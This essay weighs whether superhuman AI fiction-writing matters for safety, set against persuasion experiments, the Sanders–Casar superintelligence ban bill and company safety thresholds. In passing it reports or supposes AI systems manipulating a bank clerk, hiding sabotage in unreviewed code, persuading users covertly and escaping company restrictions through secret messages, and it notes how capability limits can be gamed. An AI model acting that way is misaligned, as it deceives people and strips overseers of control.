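If an AI wins the crime-novel test in 2028, publishers will have good reason to change how they commission books, but it is much less clear that anyone responsible for safety should respond. A novel can't break into a computer or move money, and it doesn't affect people who don't read it. For safety, it matters more whether the abilities that produced the novel would also help a system do things that can hurt people.

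### What each level implies

Arbital gives a safety implication for nearly every level of its scale. The last column below applies them to an imaginary AI that tries to persuade a bank clerk to transfer money.

| Level | Implication | The AI and the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | None of its tactics will surprise people | It uses only tricks from the bank's training manual |
| Infrahuman | A tactic may surprise people, but the overall result won't | It invents a new story and still usually fails |
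| Par-human | People can't count on winning a contest against it | It sometimes gets the money |
| High-human | It will probably notice any strategy a person would notice | It realises that the manager is on holiday |
| Superhuman | People can't fully foresee its strategies, and things too hard for people may become possible | It succeeds with a method nobody at the bank had considered |
| Efficient | It sees every opportunity a person sees | It never misses an opening that a con artist would use |
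| Strongly superhuman | It may act faster than people can react, or win from a much worse position | It moves the money on before anyone can freeze the account |

Performing a task perfectly does not by itself make a system dangerous. But people can rule out that a system could be far better than humans at a task only if they know how good a perfect performance would be, and nobody knows that for persuasion or fiction.

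Most of these implications are about contests. The clerk's judgement is a safeguard of roughly human strength, so an AI of roughly human ability may get past it. Writing a novel involves no such opponent, and an unforeseeable plot is a reason for readers to buy the book. Reaction time hardly matters, because a novel takes hours to read however quickly it was drafted. Arbital also notes that if people are worrying about losing a contest to their own AI, something has probably gone wrong already, since the system shouldn't be working against them.

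### From speed to harm

A fast system can produce more than people can check. At a company with 100 engineers, the superhuman coder described in AI 2027 would do as much coding as 90,000 copies of its best engineer. If each of the 100 engineers could review code ten times as fast as the best one writes it, together they could check about 1% of it. The rest would run unread, including any mistakes or sabotage. Such code can be dangerous without being brilliant, as long as it is good enough for the company to use.

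Code that nobody has read can delete a database when it runs. Perhaps nobody will read all 200 of a romance author's AI novels either, since that would take more than 1,000 hours, but the worst a publisher is likely to face is an embarrassing passage or a lawsuit.

Speed also makes it easy to flood people with persuasive or deceptive material, which can work even when its quality is low. A letter that fools one person in 10,000 is nearly worthless to a swindler who writes each copy by hand, but if a program sends ten million copies, they fool 1,000 people.

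Labelling such material may not help much. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written political messages moved readers' support for policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Messages labelled as AI-written moved readers about one point less than messages labelled as human-written, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Readers of fiction seem to care more about the label, perhaps because people care more about whether a person wrote a story than whether a person wrote an argument.

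A flood of novels can make new authors hard to find, as Marie Force fears, but it deceives few people about the world, because readers know that the stories are invented. Novels can carry propaganda, but they spread it slowly because each one takes hours to read.

The third danger is faster research on AI itself, and this one requires high quality. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that a system needs only to match the best human AI researchers to create extreme risks. He expects that one such system could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, which would build better systems and speed up the research again.

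Having ideas quickly isn't enough, however. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a blog post about AI 2027, explains that researchers already have more ideas than they can test, because each test means training a model on scarce computing power. A program that proposed average experiments a thousand times faster would mostly lengthen the queue. When superintelligence arrives in the scenario, research is moving 2,500 times faster than it would without AI. Second Thoughts suggests one way to reach that figure:

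10 (better choice of experiments) × 5 (more learned from each) × 2 (fewer ruined by bugs) × 25 (less computing for each) = 2,500

Three of these gains come from better judgement or better engineering, and the fourth comes from avoiding mistakes. None comes from typing faster.

The post also casts doubt on the scenario's early stages, in which a superhuman coder speeds up progress fivefold. By Amdahl's law, automating 80% of the work gives at most a fivefold speed-up, and progress also depends on computing power and data. AI that drafts novels quickly contributes almost nothing to this progress.

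### Persuasion before 2026

Persuasion is the creative ability most likely to cause harm. A writer who can make readers care about a fictional character may also be able to make voters fear a crime that never happened. Unlike most novels, persuasive messages are often aimed at people who would rather not be persuaded.

Early evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the results varied widely, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons used single written messages, so the persuader couldn't answer objections.

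In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. They had 76,977 people in Britain each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They estimated that a conversation combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 percentage points. The AI made about 22 factual claims in each such conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The experiments had no human persuaders, so they don't show whether AI is more persuasive than people.

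In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who were paid for succeeding. Quiz takers, who earned money for correct answers, chose between two answers to each of ten questions while a chat partner pushed them towards one. They followed Claude 67.5% of the time and human partners 59.9% of the time. When the partner pushed the wrong answer, they followed Claude 45.7% of the time and humans 35.4%. Claude's influence faded during the quiz, while the humans' did not. The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, so Claude outperformed a fairly weak comparison group.

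In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections, and found larger effects than video advertisements usually have. In the United States, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so it is unclear how voters would react during a real campaign.

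*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) directly compared chatbots with a campaign video. The chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted at most a minute, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns. Some of the chatbots' lead may come from conversation being a better format than video, and a human canvasser would have had the same advantage.

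### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

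The researchers sought out strong human opponents. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept the best. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They paid these debaters to research the issues and let them choose the policies. Finally, they hired professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

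| Human persuaders | How many | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and used more facts, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

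The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers then made the AI write about as little and as slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached group fell from 4.1 points to zero. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from speed and volume, since without them it argued about as well as an expert.

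Persuasion is therefore a rare case in which producing text faster directly improves the result. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely tracked how persuasive each group of humans or AI systems was, and it fell from about 37 to 12 when the AI was slowed. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people were almost no more likely to feel lied to when more of their partner's claims were false.

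Further speed may add much less danger, because people would still need time to read even an instant reply. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and an unrestricted AI typically wrote around 1,900 words in one, which takes nearly eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

Winning arguments is also different from getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people signing real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But it found no sign that the AI systems that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. The expert study therefore tested donations separately. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average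 gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

These results show superhuman persuasion in the ordinary sense, because the AI beat each stated group at a stated task, either changing a stranger's mind or getting a small donation in a short text chat. They don't show it in the strict sense. Although none of the 275 online workers and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average of 13.9 points, and the best reached 9.9, many held only about ten or twenty conversations, so the individual estimates are rough. Even if the AI had certainly beaten all 275 and they were a random sample, about 1% of such people could still be better. The experiments included no politicians, negotiators or salespeople, and nobody spoke aloud or met face to face.

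The AI's lead also shrank over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. In the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect either effect after about four and a half months.

### Getting people to listen

An AI can persuade someone only if that person has the conversation. In the experiments above, researchers paid people to have it.

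Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

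| Treatment | Shift in opinion | Shift in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The hidden version had few chances to work. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. When it brought up the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

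The tenfold gap somewhat exaggerates the difference between the methods. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but most users of the hidden version had heard its arguments days or weeks earlier, and persuasion fades. Among users whose conversations gave an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the hidden version's effect was 0.099 standard deviations, still less than a third of the open conversation's. This comparison is only suggestive, because which users it included depended on what they happened to talk about.

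Users also seem to have sensed that something was wrong. They rated the secretly persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company could manipulate users more aggressively, but it would risk losing more customers and make the manipulation easier for outside auditors to find.

A small effect could still matter if enough people used the chatbot. If ten million voters used it and it changed one vote in 100, it would change 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. But the uncertainty range for the one-point estimate includes zero, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues people already feel strongly about. An AI can therefore persuade better than a world debating champion and still have less influence than a mediocre television presenter with a large audience.

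### Whether a dangerous system must write well

One of the later milestones in AI 2027 is a "superhuman AI researcher", which would improve AI at everything, including writing novels. This raises the question of whether such a system must itself be a superhuman novelist.

An AI that does AI research may not need to be good at creative work itself, since human researchers have built programs that draft novels without being novelists, and image generators without being able to draw. A researcher does need some way to tell whether a new model's fiction has improved, which usually means asking readers. Second Thoughts points out that the pace of AI 2027 leaves little time for outside feedback, so automated tests inside the company would have to cover everything from creative writing to corporate management. The AI researcher would then need to be a good judge of fiction, as many editors are of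 novels they could never write.

There is a strong case that creative skill has little to do with danger. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* lists abilities that could make a system a serious threat, including strategic reasoning, manipulation, developing new technologies and hacking. Novel-writing isn't on the list. Even persuasion seems to depend less on storytelling than one might expect. As Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* puts it, the most persuasive bots don't need to tell the best story. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told models to use one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values, and found that supplying facts and evidence worked best.

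The opposing case treats a good novel as evidence of other abilities. To write one, a system has to plan over 80,000 words, keep track of what each character knows and believes, and notice when the plot isn't working without an automatic test. Running a long fraud takes much the same skills. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, similarly expects that models will pick up general judgement as they learn to manage large software projects, and that this judgement will carry over to other kinds of work. If he is right, improvement at one task that needs such judgement is a warning of improvement at the others. Second Thoughts leaves open whether these skills will transfer.

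How much a good novel shows about a system's other abilities depends on how the system learned to write it. Trained writers preferred, by a narrow margin, the output of models fine-tuned on one author's books, but this is weak evidence of whether those models could plan a fraud. A 450-word passage also needs hardly any planning. A coherent 300-page thriller that demanding readers loved would be much better evidence of broad ability if a general-purpose model wrote it without special training. Even then, testers could look for danger more efficiently by measuring hacking or persuasion directly.

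Failure at fiction is even weaker evidence that a system is safe. A system that can't write good comedy may still be outstanding at programming.

### Vallor's objection

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the word "superhuman" is itself harmful. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she argues that the word means "human, but more so". Superman is superhuman because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, only more intensely. A cheetah runs faster than any person, but nobody calls it superhuman. Calling a program superhuman because it solves problems quickly or accurately implies that solving problems is all there is to being human. She worries that people who accept this will value themselves and each other by their output.

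At a conference in 2023, Vallor asked Bengio how a system without empathy or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. By her account, he responded by asking whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and why a silicon machine couldn't perform the same computations.

That reply doesn't answer her point about what people value, but Bengio's case for concern doesn't depend on it. In his essays, he says that what matters is what a system can do and what goals it pursues, that it may not need consciousness to be dangerous, and that whether it has "true" intelligence is a distraction. Vallor agrees that powerful and unreliable AI urgently needs better control. They could agree on every risk posed by a particular system and still disagree about whether to call it superhuman.

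Using "superhuman" only for a stated task answers much of the objection. Calling Stockfish superhuman at chess implies nothing about Magnus Carlsen's worth. The objection has more force for novels, because a novel can also give one person's account of being alive, and a machine that wins a blind comparison has beaten novelists only at producing text that readers like.

Bengio also offers a way to see how much crossing a threshold adds to the risk. He defines superhuman AI as AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks, and asks experts to estimate four probabilities:

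risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]

Claim A is that a medium-sized company could afford to build superhuman AI within ten years. Claim B is that somebody then deliberately tells it to do something catastrophic. Claim C is that somebody's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of self-preservation. Claim D is that existing defences protect everyone anyway.

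As an illustration, if the four probabilities are 50%, 20%, 30% and 80%, the risk is 4.4%. Raising the probability of superhuman AI from 50% to 100% doubles the risk to 8.8%, and raising the chance that defences hold from 80% to 90% then brings it back to 4.4%. The formula treats B and C as independent, though people who are careless about one would probably be careless about the other. Still, the example shows why knowing that a system has crossed a threshold isn't enough to decide how worried to be.

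### Alarms that sound too early or too late

Superhuman speed alone is a poor warning that AI is about to become dangerous, because machines have done some tasks faster than any human for more than 80 years. Vallor mentions that Britain's Colossus computer broke codes faster than people could during the Second World War. The program that prints nothing but "meow" is also faster than any human. If speed alone triggered warnings, people would soon learn to ignore them, and might go on ignoring them when a fast system was also good at something harmful.

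Bengio notes that an AI could be catastrophic without surpassing people at everything, since even a virus, which has essentially no intelligence, could destroy humanity. AI 2027 defines superintelligence roughly as AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A warning based on that definition would not come while even one living novelist still wrote better comedy than AI. In the scenario, it would come only once AI research was moving 2,500 times faster than it otherwise would, which amounts to nearly seven years of progress a day.

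| System | Faster than any human at something? | Better than the best human at everything? | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that prints "meow" | Yes | No | None |
| A program that drafts a romance in 45 minutes | Yes | No | Little |
| A chatbot that out-argues elite debaters | Yes | No | Real, but limited by how many people talk to it |
| An AI that matches the best AI researchers at human speed, runs as 100,000 copies and writes bad novels | Not necessarily | No | Possibly extreme |

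The speed alarm gives the same result for the first three systems, though only the third poses much of a threat. The second alarm doesn't go off for any of the four. A single copy of the fourth system isn't superhuman at anything, since it matches the best people and works no faster than they do, but the system could be the most dangerous of the four because there are 100,000 copies.

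## Where laws and company limits draw the line

Anyone who wants to restrict dangerous AI has to state which systems the restriction covers. One way is to compare a system with people and restrict it if, for example, it beats them at most tasks. Another is to ask what harm it could do, such as helping someone make a nerve agent. A bill now before the US Congress uses both tests.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

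On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, and they introduced it on 23 September. People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, but it has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

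The sponsors' definition seems to have narrowed between the announcement and the bill. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a wide variety of fields or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill itself covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A system that matches people at 40 tasks out of 100 and does worse at the other 60 arguably meets the summary's definition but not the bill's.

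Neither definition states the comparison group, so the same system could be legal if "human" means the best specialist in each field and illegal if it means an average adult. The word "most" also requires a list of domains, and the result depends on how finely someone divides that list. Suppose an AI beats people in four of ten domains, including writing. That is 40%, so it would be legal. If a prosecutor splits writing into novels, short stories, scripts, speeches, advertisements and reviews, and the AI wins all six, it beats people in nine of 15 domains, or 60%, and would be illegal.

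A system is also illegal under the bill if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. In the summary's version, disempowerment included "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". This test is about harm and doesn't compare the system with people, so an AI that writes bad novels and loses at chess would still be illegal if it could do this. The test would not cover Bengio's example of a virus that destroys humanity, because a virus can't plan.

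It is hard to see how anyone could test for this ability directly, since the only conclusive demonstration would be a catastrophe. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* makes this objection to proposals that would ban AI based on whether it could lead to human extinction. It argues that the law has to act before the harm occurs, and that nuclear treaties worked because they banned concrete precursors to a bomb.

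The bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" is an attempt to do something similar. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three: a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. The list also includes the ability to hack into computers by getting around restrictions and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. A system with even one of these traits would be illegal.

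The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Stan reports that the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its staff and set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

### A novelist and an illustrator under the bill

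A hypothetical program turns a one-page brief into an 80,000-word novel in 45 minutes and illustrates it in another 12. Readers like its books as much as those of the best living novelists, but it does nothing else. The table compares it with a general-purpose chatbot that writes equally good novels and also writes code, answers legal questions and runs other software.

| Clause | Novel-and-picture program | General-purpose chatbot |
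|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks (the summary) | No | Probably, if "people" means average adults |
| Beats people in most domains or tasks (the bill) | No | Depends on which people and which list of domains |
| Could destroy or disempower humanity | No | Hard to test |
| Can help design weapons | No | Depends on what it knows and what its safeguards block |
| Can deceive people | Possibly | Probably |
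| Can modify its own functions | No | Possibly, if it can change its own code or training |
| Can get around restrictions to hack into computers | No | Some can |
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | No | Arguably |
| Used at least 10^25 operations in training | Probably not | Probably, if it is a leading model |

The bill's main definition of superintelligence does not cover the program, because fiction and illustration are only two domains. Better novels or a millionfold increase in speed would not change that. This is sensible if the law's purpose is to prevent catastrophes, but it means that being a superhuman novelist has almost no bearing on whether a program counts as superintelligence under the bill.

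The deception clause is the most likely to apply to the program. A program that writes good crime novels can write a letter that a swindler might send to a widow. The letter deceives only a character in the novel, but if someone emails it to a real widow, it deceives her, even though the program did the same work. If the ability to write a convincing lie is enough, the clause covers almost any program that writes well. A court could instead decide that it covers only systems that deceive people on their own initiative, or only deception serious enough to lead towards superintelligence.

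The computing threshold treats the two systems very differently. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations needed to train a language model at

6 × (number of adjustable values in the model) × (number of tokens in its training text)

Training a specialised novel-writing model with eight billion adjustable values on a trillion tokens would take about 4.8 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/200 of the threshold. Training a chatbot with 200 billion values on 15 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^25, so it would be covered. The answer is less clear if a developer makes the novel-writing model by training a large chatbot further on fiction, as in the experiments on imitating famous authors. The extra training takes very few operations, but those used in the chatbot's original training may count too.

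Training computation is easier to measure than performance compared with "humans" or the ability to disempower them, but it is a poor guide to what a particular system can do. A small specialised model might help design a pathogen while a huge one refuses to.

### Does the bill ban today's AI?

Schlangen (2026), in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI for What Tomorrow's AI Might Do*, argues that the ban would cover today's AI. The sponsors said in their September press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are precursor traits, and either is enough for the ban to apply.

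Schlangen also cites METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. People could argue about whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but the clause also covers systems that "automate" research, and the bill sets no minimum amount of automation.

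The sponsors could reply that a model automates "the process" of research only if it does all of the work, including deciding which experiments to run. That reading would exclude a model that writes code for human researchers, but it is harder to reconcile with the sponsors' press release, which described current models as already automating research.

Other parts of the bill make this ambiguity more serious. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, and the ban extends to possessing, funding or internally using a prohibited system. A romance author who runs a capable open model at home possesses it. It is unclear whether a chatbot subscription counts as funding a banned system, and a subscriber could face prison if it does.

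The sponsors may not see covering today's AI as a mistake. They want to stop the most advanced work now, and their case rests largely on what current systems have done. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases of their AI escaping control and hacking into other companies' systems. It also says that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

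None of these incidents required an AI that beats people in most domains, so they support the clauses about hacking and other specific dangers much better than they support the definition that compares AI with people.

The sponsors also argue that companies can't be trusted to limit themselves. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to stop or pause if their technology advances faster than their safeguards, but argues that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk, according to Roll Call. The campaigner Andrea Miotti, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), also wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

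This is a good argument for a binding law, but it doesn't show that the law needs such loose wording. The computing threshold would be enough to pause every leading model, and developers can check it before they start training. Once the pause ends, a model that is illegal only because of its size could get a charter, while one with a precursor trait would presumably remain illegal until its developer removed the trait. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise such removals. That might work for a model that has learned to resist being shut down, but it is less clear how anyone would remove a model's ability to deceive people and leave it able to write a murder mystery.

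### Bills with narrower tests

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, also defines artificial superintelligence by comparison with people. But it also requires that the system be able to operate autonomously for long periods and potentially be able to modify itself.

The extra conditions exclude more systems. A chatbot that answers questions better than people in most fields, but stops after each answer, would meet the human comparison but not the full definition. The program that writes a novel in 45 minutes would also fall outside it because, although it works without help, it pursues a single narrow task and then stops. A program that ran a publishing company for a year, chose its own projects and rewrote its own code might qualify if it also outperformed people in most other domains. METR's time horizons don't show whether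 a system meets the condition about long autonomous operation, because they don't measure how long it can run unsupervised.

The 2025 bill also uses its definitions differently, to set up a testing programme instead of a ban. The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to start evaluating the most advanced systems, and developers who refused to comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill's stated aim, in the text on congress.wiki, is to base regulatory decisions on empirical testing. An ambiguous definition does less damage in such a law, because developers whose systems it covers face testing rather than prison.

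The 2025 bill sets its threshold for an advanced system at 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the 2026 Sanders and Casar bill. The chatbot in the example above, at 1.8 × 10^25, would be paused under the 2026 bill but would not have to be tested under the 2025 one. Congress Docket notes that the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, subject to approval by Congress. This is useful because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing.

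A bipartisan bill from Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan would monitor how well the most advanced AI systems can carry out AI research on their own, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The monitoring would include systems that companies use internally and haven't released. It would cover only this ability, so a system's skill at creative work such as writing fiction would not matter.

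California already has a law with a threshold based on harm. The text on CounselStack defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Applying this definition requires estimating what people will do with the model, not deciding whether it is better than a human at anything, and experts can disagree about that estimate as much as critics disagree about a novel.

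### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI developers' safety policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises to add safeguards or stop. The policies mostly define these thresholds by possible harm.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of ability: making biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and improving AI itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the "Critical" level if it could open up new ones. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model is High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

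None of these laws or company limits covers how fast or how well a model writes fiction. A model that wrote a novel in 45 minutes would easily pass OpenAI's framework, as would one that wrote better than anyone alive.

OpenAI does compare models with people, though, when it defines how good a model must be at AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of the Critical threshold is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 similarly had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. These comparisons are much easier to use than "human cognitive performance" because they name the job and the kind of person who does it.

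The three leading developers have treated persuasion differently. OpenAI's original 2023 framework rated it by comparison with people. A Medium rating meant roughly as persuasive as an opinion article in a reputable newspaper, and High meant as persuasive as the most effective politicians. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and left it to other measures, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse.

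Anthropic acknowledged in its 2024 policy that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but considered the ability too poorly understood to set a threshold. The thresholds in its February 2026 rewrite still focused on weapons, sabotage and automated research. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025, with a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

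The persuasion experiments of 2026 would therefore count differently under each policy. An AI that beats champion debaters is well past OpenAI's old Medium level, but no politicians took part, so the results can't show whether it reached High. Under Google DeepMind's test, evaluators would also have to show that the AI could change people's behaviour where it matters and on a large scale, and the hidden chatbot's small effect suggests this is much harder than beating debaters. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the legal question would be whether the AI deceived anyone, and an AI that persuaded millions of voters with accurate facts might not count as deceptive.

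Harm-based thresholds are hard to apply when the evidence is incomplete. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) recounts that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in one of its models. This is a weaker finding than that the model has reached the Critical level, and a threshold is of little use unless the company has decided in advance which finding triggers the safeguards. Bilge and his co-author Andrea Miotti, who campaign against superintelligence, also cite a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for these assessments. A company can change both its threshold and the people who check it, which is the sponsors' main complaint about voluntary limits.

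### OpenAI's limit on exceeding people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Unlike the Sanders and Casar bill, the proposal would allow superhuman systems, but only in stages.

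Such limits need a number that every developer can calculate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

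Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. These multiply to 1/1,024, and the model's score is the fourth root of 1,024, or about 5.7. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among five or six equally likely tokens each time. A lower score is better, so a limit would set a minimum score that no model may go below until its developer has shown that the model is safe.

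The measure needs no judges, is easy to calculate and falls gradually as models improve, so a developer can see a limit approaching. It also doesn't require agreement on a list of human tasks.

But perplexity doesn't have a useful human level either. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* that people predicted text worse than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, AI became superhuman years before it could write a coherent short story. A limit on how far AI may exceed people would need a basis other than human perplexity, such as the perplexity at which models start to outperform experts at hacking.

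Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

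The last objection would also undermine any attempt to link perplexity to danger. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finishing a programming task without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Of two models with the same perplexity, the one with far more of this training may be far better at hacking. A developer near the limit would have a strong incentive to improve its model with reinforcement learning, because the limit doesn't measure those gains.

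The score may also be easy to game. Suppose a model gives "door" a 90% probability and "window" 10%, and the next word is "door". Its perplexity on that word is 1.11. If its developer makes it report 60% and 40% instead, the perplexity rises to 1.67 and the model looks weaker. "Door" is still the most likely word, so the model can write exactly the same text as before.

Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare between developers, because their models split text into tokens differently. For example, two models might give a 1,000-character passage the same overall probability, 1 in 2^800, while one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200.

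| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 250 | 200 |
| Perplexity | 2^(800/250) = 9.2 | 2^(800/200) = 16 |
| Bits per character | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Dividing a prediction score by the number of tokens can make one model seem much better than another, even when both predict the passage equally well. Dividing by characters instead fixes this, but developers would still have to agree on the passages. The test needs text that none of the models was trained on, because a model predicts a passage better if it was in the training data. Developers would also have to agree on the kind of text, since one model may be better at predicting legal contracts and another at dialogue.

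### Why perplexity can't grade a novel

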